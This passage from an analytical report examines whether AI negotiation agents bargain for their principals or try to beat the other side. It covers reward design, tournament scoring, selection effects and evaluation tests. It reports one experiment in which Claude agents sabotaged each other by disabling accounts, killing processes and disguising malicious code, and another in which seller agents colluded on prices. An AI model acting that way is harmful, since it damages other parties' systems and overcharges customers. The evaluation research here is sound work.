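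Levine concluded that no fixed distribution of weights fits both halves of the data. The model works much better if people care less about the money of an opponent who seems spiteful, so that a greedy demand makes the responder more hostile. Treating α as a constant leaves out this reaction. If a high opening price raises an agent's weight, a hard bargainer that wants only money could lose the deal by making the other side hostile.

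Levine also proves that any responder with an α below 1 accepts an even split, because the threshold stays under one half until α reaches 1. A cautious agent could therefore avoid most refusals by offering half, if it knows the size of the surplus. The players in an ultimatum game can see the $10, but the supplier's agent doesn't know how large the surplus is, so it can't offer half.

Uncertainty about α can delay agreement even when both sides know the monetary payoffs. Kohler (2012), in *Incomplete Information about Social Preferences Explains Equal Division and Delay in Bargaining*, observes that people in experiments delay agreement even when both know everything the experimenter controls. Kohler attributes the delay to the one thing still hidden, how much each side cares about the other's payoff.

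Bluffing makes α even harder to infer. A buyer that wants only money can claim that it would rather buy nothing than pay more than $86.67. If the seller believes it, the Nash price is $73.33, the same as if the claim were true. A sense of fairness can produce the same behaviour. *Fairness motivation in bargaining* (Birkeland and Tungodden, 2013) shows that a bargainer's lowest acceptable share rises with the weight it puts on fairness, and that two people who each believe they deserve more than half may have no deal they can both accept, even if neither is spiteful.

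The bluffer and the agent with a real relative aim behave differently only when the final offer is above the declared limit. At $90, the bluffer accepts and gains $10, while the agent with the real relative aim walks away. Sellers who have seen many bluffers accept such offers will stop believing declared limits. They will then offer $90 even to a buyer's agent that is telling the truth, and that agent will turn it down.

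## Where could an aim to beat the other side come from?

Few principals would want an agent that turns down a profitable deal because the other side would gain too much, unless the two sides are rivals. Language models also don't seem to bargain this way by default. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents in a bargaining game. Agents based on GPT-4o could match people's earnings, but they tended to make concessions and propose deals the other side was likely to accept. Such agents are more likely to lose their principal's money by conceding too much than by trying to hurt the other side.

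An unintended α above zero therefore needs another explanation. It could come from a careless word in the mandate, the reward used in training, a ranking, or the way developers choose which agents to keep.

### The wording of the mandate

The supplier's manager might tell the agent to "get the best price you can" or to "beat the buyer". The first instruction sets an own-payoff aim, but the second is ambiguous. An agent might read it as encouragement to haggle hard, which would change its tactics but not the final offers it accepts. It might also take the words literally and try to gain more than the buyer does. It would then refuse a final offer of $79 for the box and forgo a $19 gain.

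Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to give these two instructions to otherwise identical agents and compare the final offers they refuse. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary broader things, such as an agent's personality, tactics or mood.

Some of them use social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much a person cares about other people's payoffs. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) applies the standard test to language models. The subject makes six choices, each among nine ways to divide resources with someone else, and the average choice converts to an angle. At zero degrees the subject cares only about itself, and at negative angles it dislikes the other's gain. α is roughly minus the tangent of the angle. A subject counts as competitive below −12.04°, which is an α above about 0.21, so an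 agent with an α of 0.2 would still count as an individualist.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) gave such orientations to the leaders of simulated groups. Its competitive leaders had angles between −12.04° and −45°, or an α of about 0.2 to 1. A developer can therefore specify a relative aim quite precisely, but it is less clear how far the model will act on it. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) varied the angle for agents trading resources in a game. Agents with low angles rejected more trades and far more often asked for more than they offered. One possible explanation the researchers give for their results is that the models have a prosocial tendency that such prompts can't fully override. *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025) compared "proself" agents with prosocial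 ones. The proself agents more often delivered less than they had promised, and ended up with resources worth 300.3 on average, against 343.0 for the prosocial agents.

Greed alone could explain both results. An agent that cares only about its own payoff will also reject stingy trades, and it will break promises if it expects to get away with it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) distinguishes the two aims, calling them "individualistic" and "competitive". But the study sorted its agents' reasoning into only two categories, prosocial and individualistic, on the grounds that agents in its games don't reason about the difference between their own payoff and the others'. That may be true, but without a competitive category, the study couldn't have identified a competitive agent.

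Tough tactics don't require a relative aim either. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), language models negotiated with each other during a game of conquest, and the researchers made one of them negotiate more aggressively. Its direct acceptances fell from 68.5% to 51.5%, but it still closed about as many deals (95.1%, up from 93.9%), and its win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%. It pressed for better terms and then agreed, as an agent with an α of zero would. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a competition in which dominant agents also earned more points when they reached a deal, though they created less value with the other side.

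Prompting an agent to take on a mood can stop it from reaching a deal. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) assigned emotions to buyers' agents and found that angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of negotiations and happy ones in 28.91%. A buyer that refuses almost every offer looks as if it has a very large α, but these prompts changed the agent's manner and didn't ask it to reduce the seller's profit. A manager who tells an agent to "be ruthless" might lose deals for the same reason.

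The mandate also affects the price in ways unrelated to rivalry. Liang and Xu told their agents how patient to be, and this setting accounted for 90% of the variation that their design could explain in how the surplus was divided. A patient agent gets a better price because it is more willing to wait, so a large change in price after a change in the prompt is not evidence that the agent has started to give weight to the counterparty's gain.

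### What training rewards

Training can give an agent an aim that isn't in its mandate. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt a task many times, score each attempt, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the score subtracts the counterparty's gain, training rewards the model for doing well relative to the counterparty.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, did this deliberately. They used the game Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player is privately told what each item is worth to it, and can score at most 10 points. The players exchange messages, then each privately submits a proposal for what it will take. If the two proposals don't add up to exactly the items available, both score zero.

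If *X* is a player's own score and *Y* is the other player's, the reward was

reward = *X* + λ × *Y*

In the terms used here, λ is −α. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 with three values of λ.

| Reward | Formula | α | Average reward in self-play | Average reward with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | *X* + *Y* | −1 | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Semi-competitive | *X* | 0 | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
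| Strictly competitive | *X* − *Y* | 1 | always 0 | no full test |

The highest possible reward was 19 in the cooperative version and 10 in the others, so the rows aren't directly comparable. With people, the model's reward rose about 2.5 times under the cooperative formula and 6 times under the semi-competitive one.

The training used self-play, in which a model practises against a copy of itself. In each round, two copies played 500 games, which gave 1,000 dialogues, one from each player's side. The researchers trained the model further on only the dialogues with above-average rewards, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. Crowd workers, paid mostly by the point, then played 1,175 games against various versions of the model.

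Most of the improvement came from reaching agreement more often. Under the semi-competitive reward, the share of games with people that ended in agreement rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. The model had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but it hadn't become noticeably better at bargaining. Among games that ended in agreement, more training didn't raise its scores against people.

Liao and colleagues trained a model through self-play with a strictly competitive reward and found no significant improvement when they tested each version in 100 games against GPT-4. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without agreement. This reward should have suited self-play best, because self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. In some zero-sum games, it is also guaranteed in theory to find the best strategy, given a large enough model and enough computing power.

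The model behaved this way because it had learned to write down what the other player should receive instead of what it wanted for itself, though the result looks like spite. Two copies that make this mistake can produce matching proposals, but a person who follows the rules won't match them. Liao and colleagues attribute this mistake to the small number of agreements under this reward, which left the model few successful games to learn from, including some that had succeeded through the same mistake.

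The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a capable agent would learn from such a reward. GPT-3.5 could barely play the game before training, and the models of 2026 are far more capable. The reward formula is more informative. Suppose a hat is worth nothing to one player and 5 points to the other. Under the semi-competitive reward, the first player loses nothing by giving the hat away and may get something in return. But giving it away under the strictly competitive reward lowers that player's reward by 5 points, so the player should keep it.

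A more recent experiment left the counterparty's gain out of the reward. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained two sizes of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3 to buy and sell consumer goods, with each side's reservation price secret. The models first imitated transcripts in which another model, DeepSeek-R1, bargained against itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1 and received a reward after each negotiation:

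reward = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × successful commands + 0.5 × consistency + own share of the surplus

The first three terms kept the agent's commands usable and its offers consistent. The last term was zero if there was no deal. For the box of machine parts, this term gives the seller's agent 0.125 for selling at $65 and zero for walking away, so the agent should sell. If the term had been the seller's share minus the buyer's, selling at $65 would have scored −0.75, and the same training would have favoured walking away.

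The two stages of training had opposite effects. Imitation made the agents hold out for more. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share as a seller rose from 32.5% to 60.6%. The larger model, also as a seller, closed 49.3% of the deals that could have benefited both sides, down from 97.3%. Practice with the reward then raised the larger model's closing rate to 99.0%, but its share fell back to 40.2%, almost exactly where it had started.

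So the reward for own surplus made agents too eager to sign, which is the opposite of what a relative aim does. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the surplus term, which was zero both when an agent sensibly walked away and when it accepted a deal at a loss, so only signing could raise it above zero. When no price could suit both sides, the smaller model, as a seller against GPT-4.1, agreed to a loss in 0.5% of cases after imitation and in 4% after practice with the reward. They also point out that the reward gave the model no reason to push its opponents into mistakes, and such mistakes stayed close to zero.

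Their training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares the model's own attempts with each other, though its name could suggest a contest with the counterparty. The model attempts the same negotiation eight times, and the method compares each attempt with the average of the eight, without using GPT-4.1's gain. If most attempts sell the box for about $75 and one sells it for $85, the training makes the behaviour behind the $85 sale more likely.

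### How a tournament keeps score

A ranking compares an agent with its opponents. In a round-robin tournament, every agent bargains with every other, usually in both roles, and the organisers combine the results into a table. Head-to-head ratings such as Elo, which chess uses, instead update after each match, and an agent gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Unlike a chess game, a negotiation has no clear winner. It ends with a price or no deal, so the organisers have to decide what counts as doing well.

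For a seller's agent with the box, four plausible scores look like this:

| Result | Own surplus | Own share | Difference in shares | Win or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $95 | $35 | 87.5% | +75 points | Win |
| Deal at $81 | $21 | 52.5% | +5 points | Win |
| Deal at $65 | $5 | 12.5% | −75 points | Loss |
| No deal | $0 | 0% | 0, if it counts as a tie | Draw |

The first two scores rank a deal at $65 above no deal, and the last two rank it below. Counting wins also treats $81 and $95 as equally good. An agent that sells ten boxes at $81 has ten wins and earns $210, while an agent that sells five at $95 and five at $75 has only five wins but earns $250. The supplier should hire the second agent, even though a ranking by wins would put the first one on top.

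*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 language models using cases from an MBA negotiation course. It scored each meeting of two different models by the difference between their shares of the "pie", the surplus beyond both sides' outside options. A statistical model predicts this difference from the gap in the two models' skill, adjusting for who spoke first and which role each had. A model's estimated skill goes up when it does better than predicted. All the results were fitted at once, so the ranking doesn't depend on the order of the matches, as an Elo rating can.

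When every negotiation ends in a deal, ranking agents by the difference in shares is the same as ranking them by their own share, because the two shares add up to 100%. When a negotiation fails, there is no pie to divide, so the shares are undefined. If the organisers count a failure as a tie, an agent trying to rise in the ranking should refuse any deal that gives it less than half, which is how an agent with an α of 1 behaves. If they leave failures out, the incentive can be even worse. An agent that usually takes 60% from a certain opponent would lower its rating by accepting 55%, so it would do better to let the deal fail. Zhu and colleagues publish deal rates separately, so readers can check whether a model ranks high because it refuses deals. Without the models' extra planning tools, these rates ranged from 78.9% to 96.5%.

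An agent's share of the surplus also doesn't show how large the surplus was. Taking 60% of a $50 surplus earns a principal $30, and taking half of a $100 surplus earns it $50, but the first result ranks higher by share. This matters only when the terms of the deal can change the surplus. PieArena includes cases where they can and cases where they can't, and the rankings differ a lot between the two. Without the planning tools, Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the cases with several terms and eleventh in the case with only a price. When Zhu and colleagues put the same model on both sides, they measured the total surplus instead, so the benchmark tests both how much an agent wins for its own side and how much surplus the two sides create together.

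Bergemann and colleagues ran a round-robin with a score closer to what a principal wants. Five models played both roles against each other and themselves in 15,000 negotiations. Each model's score was its average share of the surplus in completed deals multiplied by its deal rate. OpenAI's o3 took 77.0% of the surplus as a seller and closed 95.6% of the possible deals, for a score of 73.6%. It opened at about three times its cost, far above the other models, and then conceded faster than they did. Because every failed deal counted as zero, it couldn't have improved its score by refusing small gains.

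A scoring rule starts to affect agents' behaviour when someone puts the resulting ranking in a prompt, uses it as a training reward, or keeps only the top-ranked agents. A table of results alone doesn't give an agent an aim, and PieArena measured existing models without training them to climb its ranking.

### Which agents get copied

The last of these is selection, which can favour a relative aim even when the score is the money each agent earns. Suppose *N* agents play a round-robin, each buying from some opponents and selling to others, and developers copy any agent that earns more than the others' average. An agent can then get ahead by earning more or by making the others earn less.

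To see how much the second route is worth, let one agent change its behaviour while the rest carry on as before. Each of the others meets it in one of their *N* − 1 negotiations and spends the remaining *N* − 2 on one another. Their average gain per negotiation is therefore

[1/(*N* − 1)] × gain against the changed agent + [(*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1)] × gain against one another

The second part doesn't depend on what the changed agent does. Subtracting the first part from the agent's own average gain leaves the quantity that selection favours:

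own gain − [1/(*N* − 1)] × the other side's gain

This is the relative payoff with α = 1/(*N* − 1), a result that goes back to Schaffer (1988). *Existence of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Remains Hard to Decide* (2017) credits Schaffer with extending the theory of evolutionarily stable strategies from infinite to finite populations. New variants can't displace such a strategy once everyone uses it. An agent with this α refuses any share below α/(1 + α), which here equals 1/*N*.

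| Agents compared | α | Smallest acceptable share | Lowest price for the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | $80 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 9.1% | $63.64 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 1.0% | $60.40 |

When there are only two agents, taking a dollar from the other side lowers the competitors' average by a dollar, but when there are 101, it lowers that average by one cent. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) reports the same pattern in biology, where spite can evolve only in finite populations and is more likely in small ones. If PieArena had ranked its 13 models by the money they earned, the α from selection would have been 1/12, or about 0.08, far below the α of 1 that comes from scoring the difference between the two sides and counting failures as ties.

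A large population doesn't remove the pressure to beat the other side if each agent's success depends only on how it compares with the one it has just met. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model of this by Morgan and Steiglitz, in which a strategy spreads according to its own payoff minus its opponent's. This corresponds to an α of 1, whatever the population size. The model also allows a "degree of spite" between 0 and 1, which works just like α. In the standard model, where how fast a strategy spreads depends on its own payoff, spite dies out.

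So the rule for selecting training dialogues can greatly change α. Liao and colleagues kept a dialogue if its reward was above the average of the round's 1,000 dialogues. The partner's dialogue was one of the other 999, so under the semi-competitive reward their filter added an α of only 1/999. If they had instead kept the better-scoring dialogue from each game, the filter would have favoured an α of 1, even with the same reward formula.

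All of this assumes that the agent's opponents are also its competitors. In a market, they may not be. Suppose suppliers choose among seller agents by how much each one earns, and manufacturers choose separately among buyer agents. A seller agent then spreads if

own gain − average gain of the other seller agents

is above zero. The buyer's gain doesn't appear, so α is zero, even with only two seller agents in the market. Say each of them receives a final offer of $64. The one with an own-payoff aim accepts and earns $4. The one with an α of 0.5 refuses, which costs the buyer $36 and earns its own principal nothing. Suppliers will prefer the first, and the buyer's loss won't save the second. The practice stage in Bergemann and colleagues' training has the same structure, because it compared the model only with its own other attempts.

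Selection among sellers can still favour toughness when buyers know about it and respond with better offers, but the seller agent then spreads because it earns more money. Selection can also favour hurting *other sellers*, for instance by taking their customers. Neither gives the agent a reason to give up money to make a buyer lose.

Separate selection is most plausible when different products serve the two sides, as with Pactum's software for large buyers. It is less plausible for general-purpose models, because the same model can work for both buyers and sellers. If one model, acting for a seller, makes a rival model look bad as a buyer's agent, it may win over buyers who use the rival. Suppose three such models did all the bargaining and met each other equally often, and firms switched to whichever earned the most overall. Then *N* would be 3 and α would be 0.5, however many negotiations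 took place. In practice this pressure is probably weak, since most firms choose a general-purpose model for other work, such as writing code, and its bargaining record hardly affects their choice.

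## How can one tell whether an agent is bargaining for its principal or against the other side?

When the surplus is fixed, an agent trying to make money for its principal and one trying to beat the other side both push for the same price. If the supplier's agent sells the box for $90, even another thousand sales at that price would show that it bargains well but not which of these goals it has.

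Economists call this an identification problem: two explanations predict the same data, so more of the same data wouldn't show which is right. To learn the agent's aim, one has to put it in a situation where the two aims lead to different choices. Even then, as Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) point out in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, a choice reflects more than preferences. A player may cooperate because it values the other's payoff, because it expects a favour in return, or because it has misjudged its opponent. A good test therefore tells the agent both sides' payoffs and what will happen after each choice it could make.

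### Refusing a final offer

Suppose an agent refuses every final offer that would give it less than $10 of a $40 surplus. Its threshold is a quarter of the surplus, so by the formula α/(1 + α) it acts as if its α were 1/3.

The refusals could also come from a sense of fairness. In the model economists usually fit, a player subtracts from its own payoff the gap between the two players' payoffs, multiplied by an "envy" weight if it is behind or a "guilt" weight if it is ahead. At $10 the agent is $20 behind, so an envy weight of 0.5 cancels its gain, just as an α of 1/3 does.

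The agent may also be bluffing out of habit, because in ordinary haggling a refusal usually brings a better offer. The tester can rule this out by having the software close the negotiation, so the agent can only accept or refuse. If the refusals then stop, the agent was holding out for more money.

The agent may also have made a mistake, such as misreading its own cost. Repeating the offers helps distinguish errors from preferences. An agent that refuses everything under $10 and accepts everything above it has a threshold, while one that refuses a tenth of all offers, good and bad, is making errors. Abels and colleagues estimate errors and preferences together, using a model that allows for an agent choosing at random some of the time and otherwise favouring better options without always picking the best. They also ran 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times to see how much the choices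 varied.

The tester can also change only the other side's gain. An agent that cares only about its principal's payoff accepts $5 for its principal whether the other side gets $35 or $5. If an agent refuses when the other side gets $35 but accepts when it gets $5, it cares about the other side's payoff, though this still doesn't show whether it wants to beat the other side or wants a fair split.

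Most of the evidence on how language models respond to final offers comes from the ultimatum game. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies in which models, like people, rejected low offers unless prompted to act as purely rational maximisers. If one instruction can remove the refusals, a principal may be able to prevent them with a line in the mandate. But in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemma accepted any positive offer. The study estimates Gemma's envy weight at about 0.45 and its guilt weight at about 0.54, whereas people usually give envy more weight than guilt. The envy estimate is hard to reconcile with Gemma's behaviour, because under the standard model of envy and guilt, a responder with that weight should refuse any share below about 24%.

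When models do punish, their behaviour looks more like enforcing a rule than like rivalry. *Outraged AI* (2025) let people and models pay to punish someone who had divided 30 units unequally with another person. The models punished more often than people and were less affected by the cost. Their punishment jumped when the split went from 15:15 to 16:14 and stayed high as the splits became more unequal, whereas people punished more as the unfairness grew. A bargaining agent that applied the models' rule would refuse $19 of a $40 surplus. Under the threshold formula, that refusal looks like an α of about 0.9, though the agent may not be trying to get ahead.

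Another weakness of the ultimatum game as a test for language models is that their training data includes descriptions of it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced sadness or disgust in models and found that most then rejected unfair offers more often, as people do. The paper warns that the models' training data may already describe this effect. An unfamiliar sale with unusual numbers would be a better test than the textbook game.

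### Paying to hurt a counterparty that is already behind

To tell rivalry from fairness, the tester can put the agent ahead. Suppose the agent has $25 of the surplus, the counterparty has $15, and the agent can pay $1 to reduce the counterparty's gain by $5. Paying changes the agent's relative payoff by −1 + 5α, so an agent with an α above 0.2 pays. A fairness-minded agent doesn't, because paying would lose it $1 and widen its lead from $10 to $14.

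| Choice | Own-payoff aim | α = 1/3 | Envy weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take $5 when the other side gets $35 | Yes | No | No |
| Take $5 when the other side gets $5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay $1 to cost the other side $5, while ahead | No | Yes | No |

The tester can find a range for α by varying how much harm the agent can do for $1. An agent that pays $1 to destroy $5 but not to destroy $2 has an α between 0.2 and 0.5. The tester should also offer the agent the chance to pay $1 for nothing, since an agent that accepts that too is confused. The harm also mustn't benefit the principal. A supplier that expects to lose $0.30 for every $1 its rival gains would be right to pay, so the prompt should make clear that the counterparty is an ordinary customer and that the two will never deal again.

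In a money-burning game, players can give up some of their own money to destroy someone else's, and some do so without a good reason. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) studied whether people punish others for using AI in a task. On average, its participants destroyed 9.65% of the maximum even when the other person hadn't used AI. A language model that occasionally pays to hurt the other side may therefore not be unusual by human standards, but its principal still loses the money.

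Nobody seems to have published this test for language models with the agent ahead and a price as low as $1 for every $5 the other side loses. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado used the same ratio but put the model behind. Both players start with 100 points, and the model gives away 50, which the game doubles. Its partner gives nothing, so the model has 50 points and the partner has 200. The model can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. A model might do this out of rivalry, to narrow the gap, or in retaliation. Across six cooperation and punishment games, models with explicit reasoning cooperated less than models without it. This fits an aim of increasing their own payoff at least as well as an aim of harming the partner.

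Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) come closest to a proper test in *neuralFOMO*. They let eight models choose among four ways of awarding points to themselves and a rival model, then revise that choice after hearing who was ahead and what the rival had supposedly chosen. In one version the options were as follows.

| Option | Own points | Rival's points | Best choice if α is |
|---|---|---|---|
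| A | 5 | 7 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 0.75 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, which meant giving up one point while the rival lost six. Rivalry would explain this choice, but so would a strong dislike of being behind, because B also moves the model from behind to ahead. Going from B to C or D means giving up more points to harm the rival while already ahead, which is worthwhile only if α is above two thirds. Llama-4-Maverick did move to options that penalised the rival heavily and reduced its own score. A model with an α of 0.3 would stop at B, so the options can't separate moderate rivalry from a dislike of being behind.

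Ramamoorthy and colleagues also describe a case of "spite-driven decision-making", in which a Qwen model gave up four points to reduce its rival's score. The available payoffs make this explanation hard to accept. The model went from 5 points against the rival's 7 to 1 point against −1, a lead of two. Another option would have given it the same lead with three more points (4 against 2). A model that cared only about its lead would have had no reason to prefer the option this one chose, so the choice may have been retaliation or a mistake.

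The prompts also presented the exercise as a 100-point evaluation and told each model whether it was leading or lagging, so a model could reasonably conclude that its task was to win. The experiment shows that some models will sacrifice points in a contest, but an agent instructed to sell a box is in a different position. The study's questionnaires add little because all the models rated themselves fairly envious, including Mistral's, which was the most cooperative in the points game. Their averages ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 on a seven-point scale.

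### Sabotage among Anthropic's agents

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described what looks like a much clearer case of hostility. The company started three copies of the same Claude model and told each to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language. None knew about the others. They soon assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them and began disabling one another's accounts, running scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguising malicious code as another agent's work.

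This doesn't pass the test of giving up some of one's own gain to hurt a counterparty that is behind. The server could run in only one language, so an agent came closer to completing its own task each time it killed a rival process. An agent with an α of zero would have had the same reason to do it. The harm was serious, but the agents caused it in order to carry out an instruction.

The way the conflicts ended is also evidence against spite. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Agents that wanted the others to fail would have had no reason to remove the code. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a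 performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their tasks.

Some of the escalation could still have been retaliation, since the agents took the interference as hostile. The experiment can't distinguish retaliation from single-minded work on the task. One could test this by giving each agent its own server after the fighting starts. An agent that then spends time breaking into a server it doesn't need has a motive besides its task.

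Another experiment from the same Anthropic report gives evidence that agents don't aim only to outdo each other. Between three and eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, sold identical goods. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny. One agent objected that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", but an agent that cared only about its lead over the other sellers would gain nothing from higher margins for everyone. Customers paid higher prices because of this cooperation, so agents can do a lot of harm even without spite.

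### Scales and fitted weights

The second of the six items in the standard test of social value orientation separates rivalrous subjects from all others. The subject is ahead in every option, and the options range from 100 points for the subject and 50 for the other person to 85 for the subject and 15 for the other person. A subject that cares only about its own score should take the 100, and so should one that cares about fairness. Only a subject whose α, the weight it puts on the other person's loss, is above 15/35, or about 0.43, should give up 15 points to reduce the other person's score by 35.

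Researchers usually report a single angle for all six items, which hides this. A subject that chooses consistently scores about −7.8° if its α is between zero and 0.43, and about −16.3° if its α is higher. The cut-off for "competitive" is −12.04°, halfway between those scores, so a consistent subject needs an α above 0.43 to cross it, about twice the α that the cut-off angle implies. An agent with an α of 0.3 would turn down a good many profitable deals but still count as an individualist. Anyone using the scale on a bargaining agent should report the answers to the second item separately.

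*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* also gave the scale to eight models without assigning them an orientation. Their average angles all fell between 8° and 37°, so none was competitive on average. This agrees with *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review that describes earlier results as mostly prosocial. But reversing the order of the options changed the averages, and GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. The angles also didn't predict how the models played a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let the prize grow.

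Abels and colleagues found a larger gap between models' test answers and their play. They gave three open-weight models 15 preference tests, then had them play three social dilemmas against partners whose strategy they knew. The models gave the partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tests, but close to zero in the games. A seller's agent that looks generous on a questionnaire may therefore bargain only for its principal, as most principals want.

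Their method can't rule out a relative aim, however, because it doesn't allow the weight on the partner's payoff to fall below zero. It does allow a taste for inequality, which was also estimated to be near zero. But a rivalrous agent likes a gap when it is ahead and dislikes one when it is behind, and the model uses the same coefficient for both, so these opposite preferences could cancel out.

Abels and colleagues tested their method by telling some agents to value inequality and then looking for that aim in the agents' choices. With a target of −1, meaning that the agent should care only about widening the gap, the average estimate from the games was −0.988. With a target of −0.5, it was only −0.270. The agents may have followed the milder instruction weakly, or the method may have missed part of the effect. A company that tests its bargaining agent for rivalry should also instruct a copy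 of the agent to act with an α of 0.3 and check that the test finds it.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) fitted a weight on the partner's payoff, which could be negative, to decisions that people and agents made in pairs. The average was 0.34 for 764 people and 0.21 for 800 agents based on Llama 3.3 70B, which corresponds to an α of −0.21. The agents were twice as likely as people to have a weight of zero or less, so a minority of them may be rivalrous, but the estimates vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The agents' average also ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 depending on which attitudes to risk the prompts had given the two agents, although the prompts did not concern rivalry.

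In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose estimating models' preferences from games with incentives and stress-testing the models before deployment. For bargaining agents, the games would have to resemble the job closely, because the standard tests predict so little. On present evidence, language models mostly put a small positive weight or none on the other side's payoff, and the signs of rivalry come mainly from prompts that set up a contest. That evidence is limited because hardly any of it comes from agents that bargain over a price for a principal.

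### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation that reports one number per agent can hide whether the agent is bargaining for its principal or against the other side. Suppose two agents each negotiate 100 sales of the box for a seller.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | 100 at $80 | 80 at $85 |
| Supplier's total gain | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Manufacturers' total gain | $2,000 | $1,200 |
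| Total surplus | $4,000 | $3,200 |

Both agents gain the same amount for the supplier, and the second scores better on the difference between the two sides' gains. Only the deal rate and the total gain show that the second agent lost 20 sales worth $800. It could have lost them by trying to come out ahead of the other side, but an agent trying only to maximize its own side's payoff could also lose them by asking for more and accepting the risk of no deal.

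*AgenticPay*, a benchmark with 111 buying and selling tasks by Liu, Gu and Song (2026), separates the two sides better than most. It gives each negotiation a BuyerScore, a SellerScore and a GlobalScore. If *r*_b and *r*_s are the buyer's and seller's shares of the surplus, a valid deal scores

BuyerScore = *d* × (30 + 55 × *r*_b + 15)

SellerScore = *d* × (30 + 55 × *r*_s + 15)

GlobalScore = *d* × (30 + 55 × 4 × *r*_b × *r*_s + 15)

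The 30 points are for reaching a deal and the 15 are for efficiency. The discount *d* starts at 1 and falls by 1% with each further round. For the box, a deal in the first round would score as follows.

| Result | SellerScore | BuyerScore | GlobalScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $80 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 100 |
| Deal at $95 | 93.1 | 51.9 | 69.1 |
| Deal at $60 | 45 | 100 | 45 |
| No deal | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |

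GlobalScore depends on how equally the agents split the surplus as well as on its size. All three deals create $40, but the score falls from 100 to 45 as the split becomes less equal. A low GlobalScore could mean that the agents wasted money, or only that one of them bargained well. SellerScore gives 45 points for selling at cost, which earns the supplier nothing, so an agent trained on it would learn to accept almost any deal.

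Liu and colleagues publish the parts separately, so readers can work out some of what happened. When GPT-5.2 played both sides, it closed every deal, with a SellerScore of 81.1 and a BuyerScore of 58.5. Applying the formulas, the seller's side took roughly 71% of the surplus. That gap can't come from one side having a more skilled model, since both used the same one.

An agent may fail to close deals even if it isn't trying to keep the other side from gaining. In AgenticPay, Llama 3.1 8B closed only 51.4% of its deals, but in 46.3% of its failures the two sides had come within five units of each other before time ran out, which Liu and colleagues attribute to poor convergence. AgenticPay counts a deal only when both agents propose the same price, so a negotiation can fail without either agent refusing a clear final offer. An evaluation meant to detect whether an agent is bargaining against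 the other side should also record the last offer each agent turned down and what that offer was worth to its principal.

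## How does bargaining with joint gains differ, and do AI agents find the gains?

Price has been the only open term in the sale of the box, so the two agents could waste money only by failing to agree. In most commercial contracts, the two sides also negotiate quantity, delivery, payment dates or warranties. If they value these terms differently, some packages are better for both sides than others, so the agents can also waste money by agreeing to a worse package.

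Suppose the supplier can deliver in two days instead of two weeks. Fast delivery raises its cost from $60 to $70 and raises the box's value to the manufacturer from $100 to $130, so the surplus grows from $40 to $60. If the agents were about to settle on slow delivery at $80, they could switch to fast delivery at $95. The manufacturer would pay $15 more for something worth $30 more to it, leaving it $15 better off. The supplier would collect $15 more and spend $10 more, leaving it $5 better off.

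Richard Walton and Robert McKersie, who studied talks between unions and employers, called this integrative bargaining in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965). The parties' choice of terms changes the size of the surplus, while in distributive bargaining they only divide it. The two usually occur together. Fast delivery at any price between $90 and $110 leaves both sides better off than slow delivery at $80, so the agents still have to divide the extra $20.

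### A larger surplus and a relative aim

Two agents with own-payoff aims will both accept fast delivery at $95. A seller's agent with a relative weight of α counts its own extra $5 and subtracts α times the buyer's extra $15, so it refuses the switch if α is above 1/3. In general, it agrees to enlarge the surplus only if

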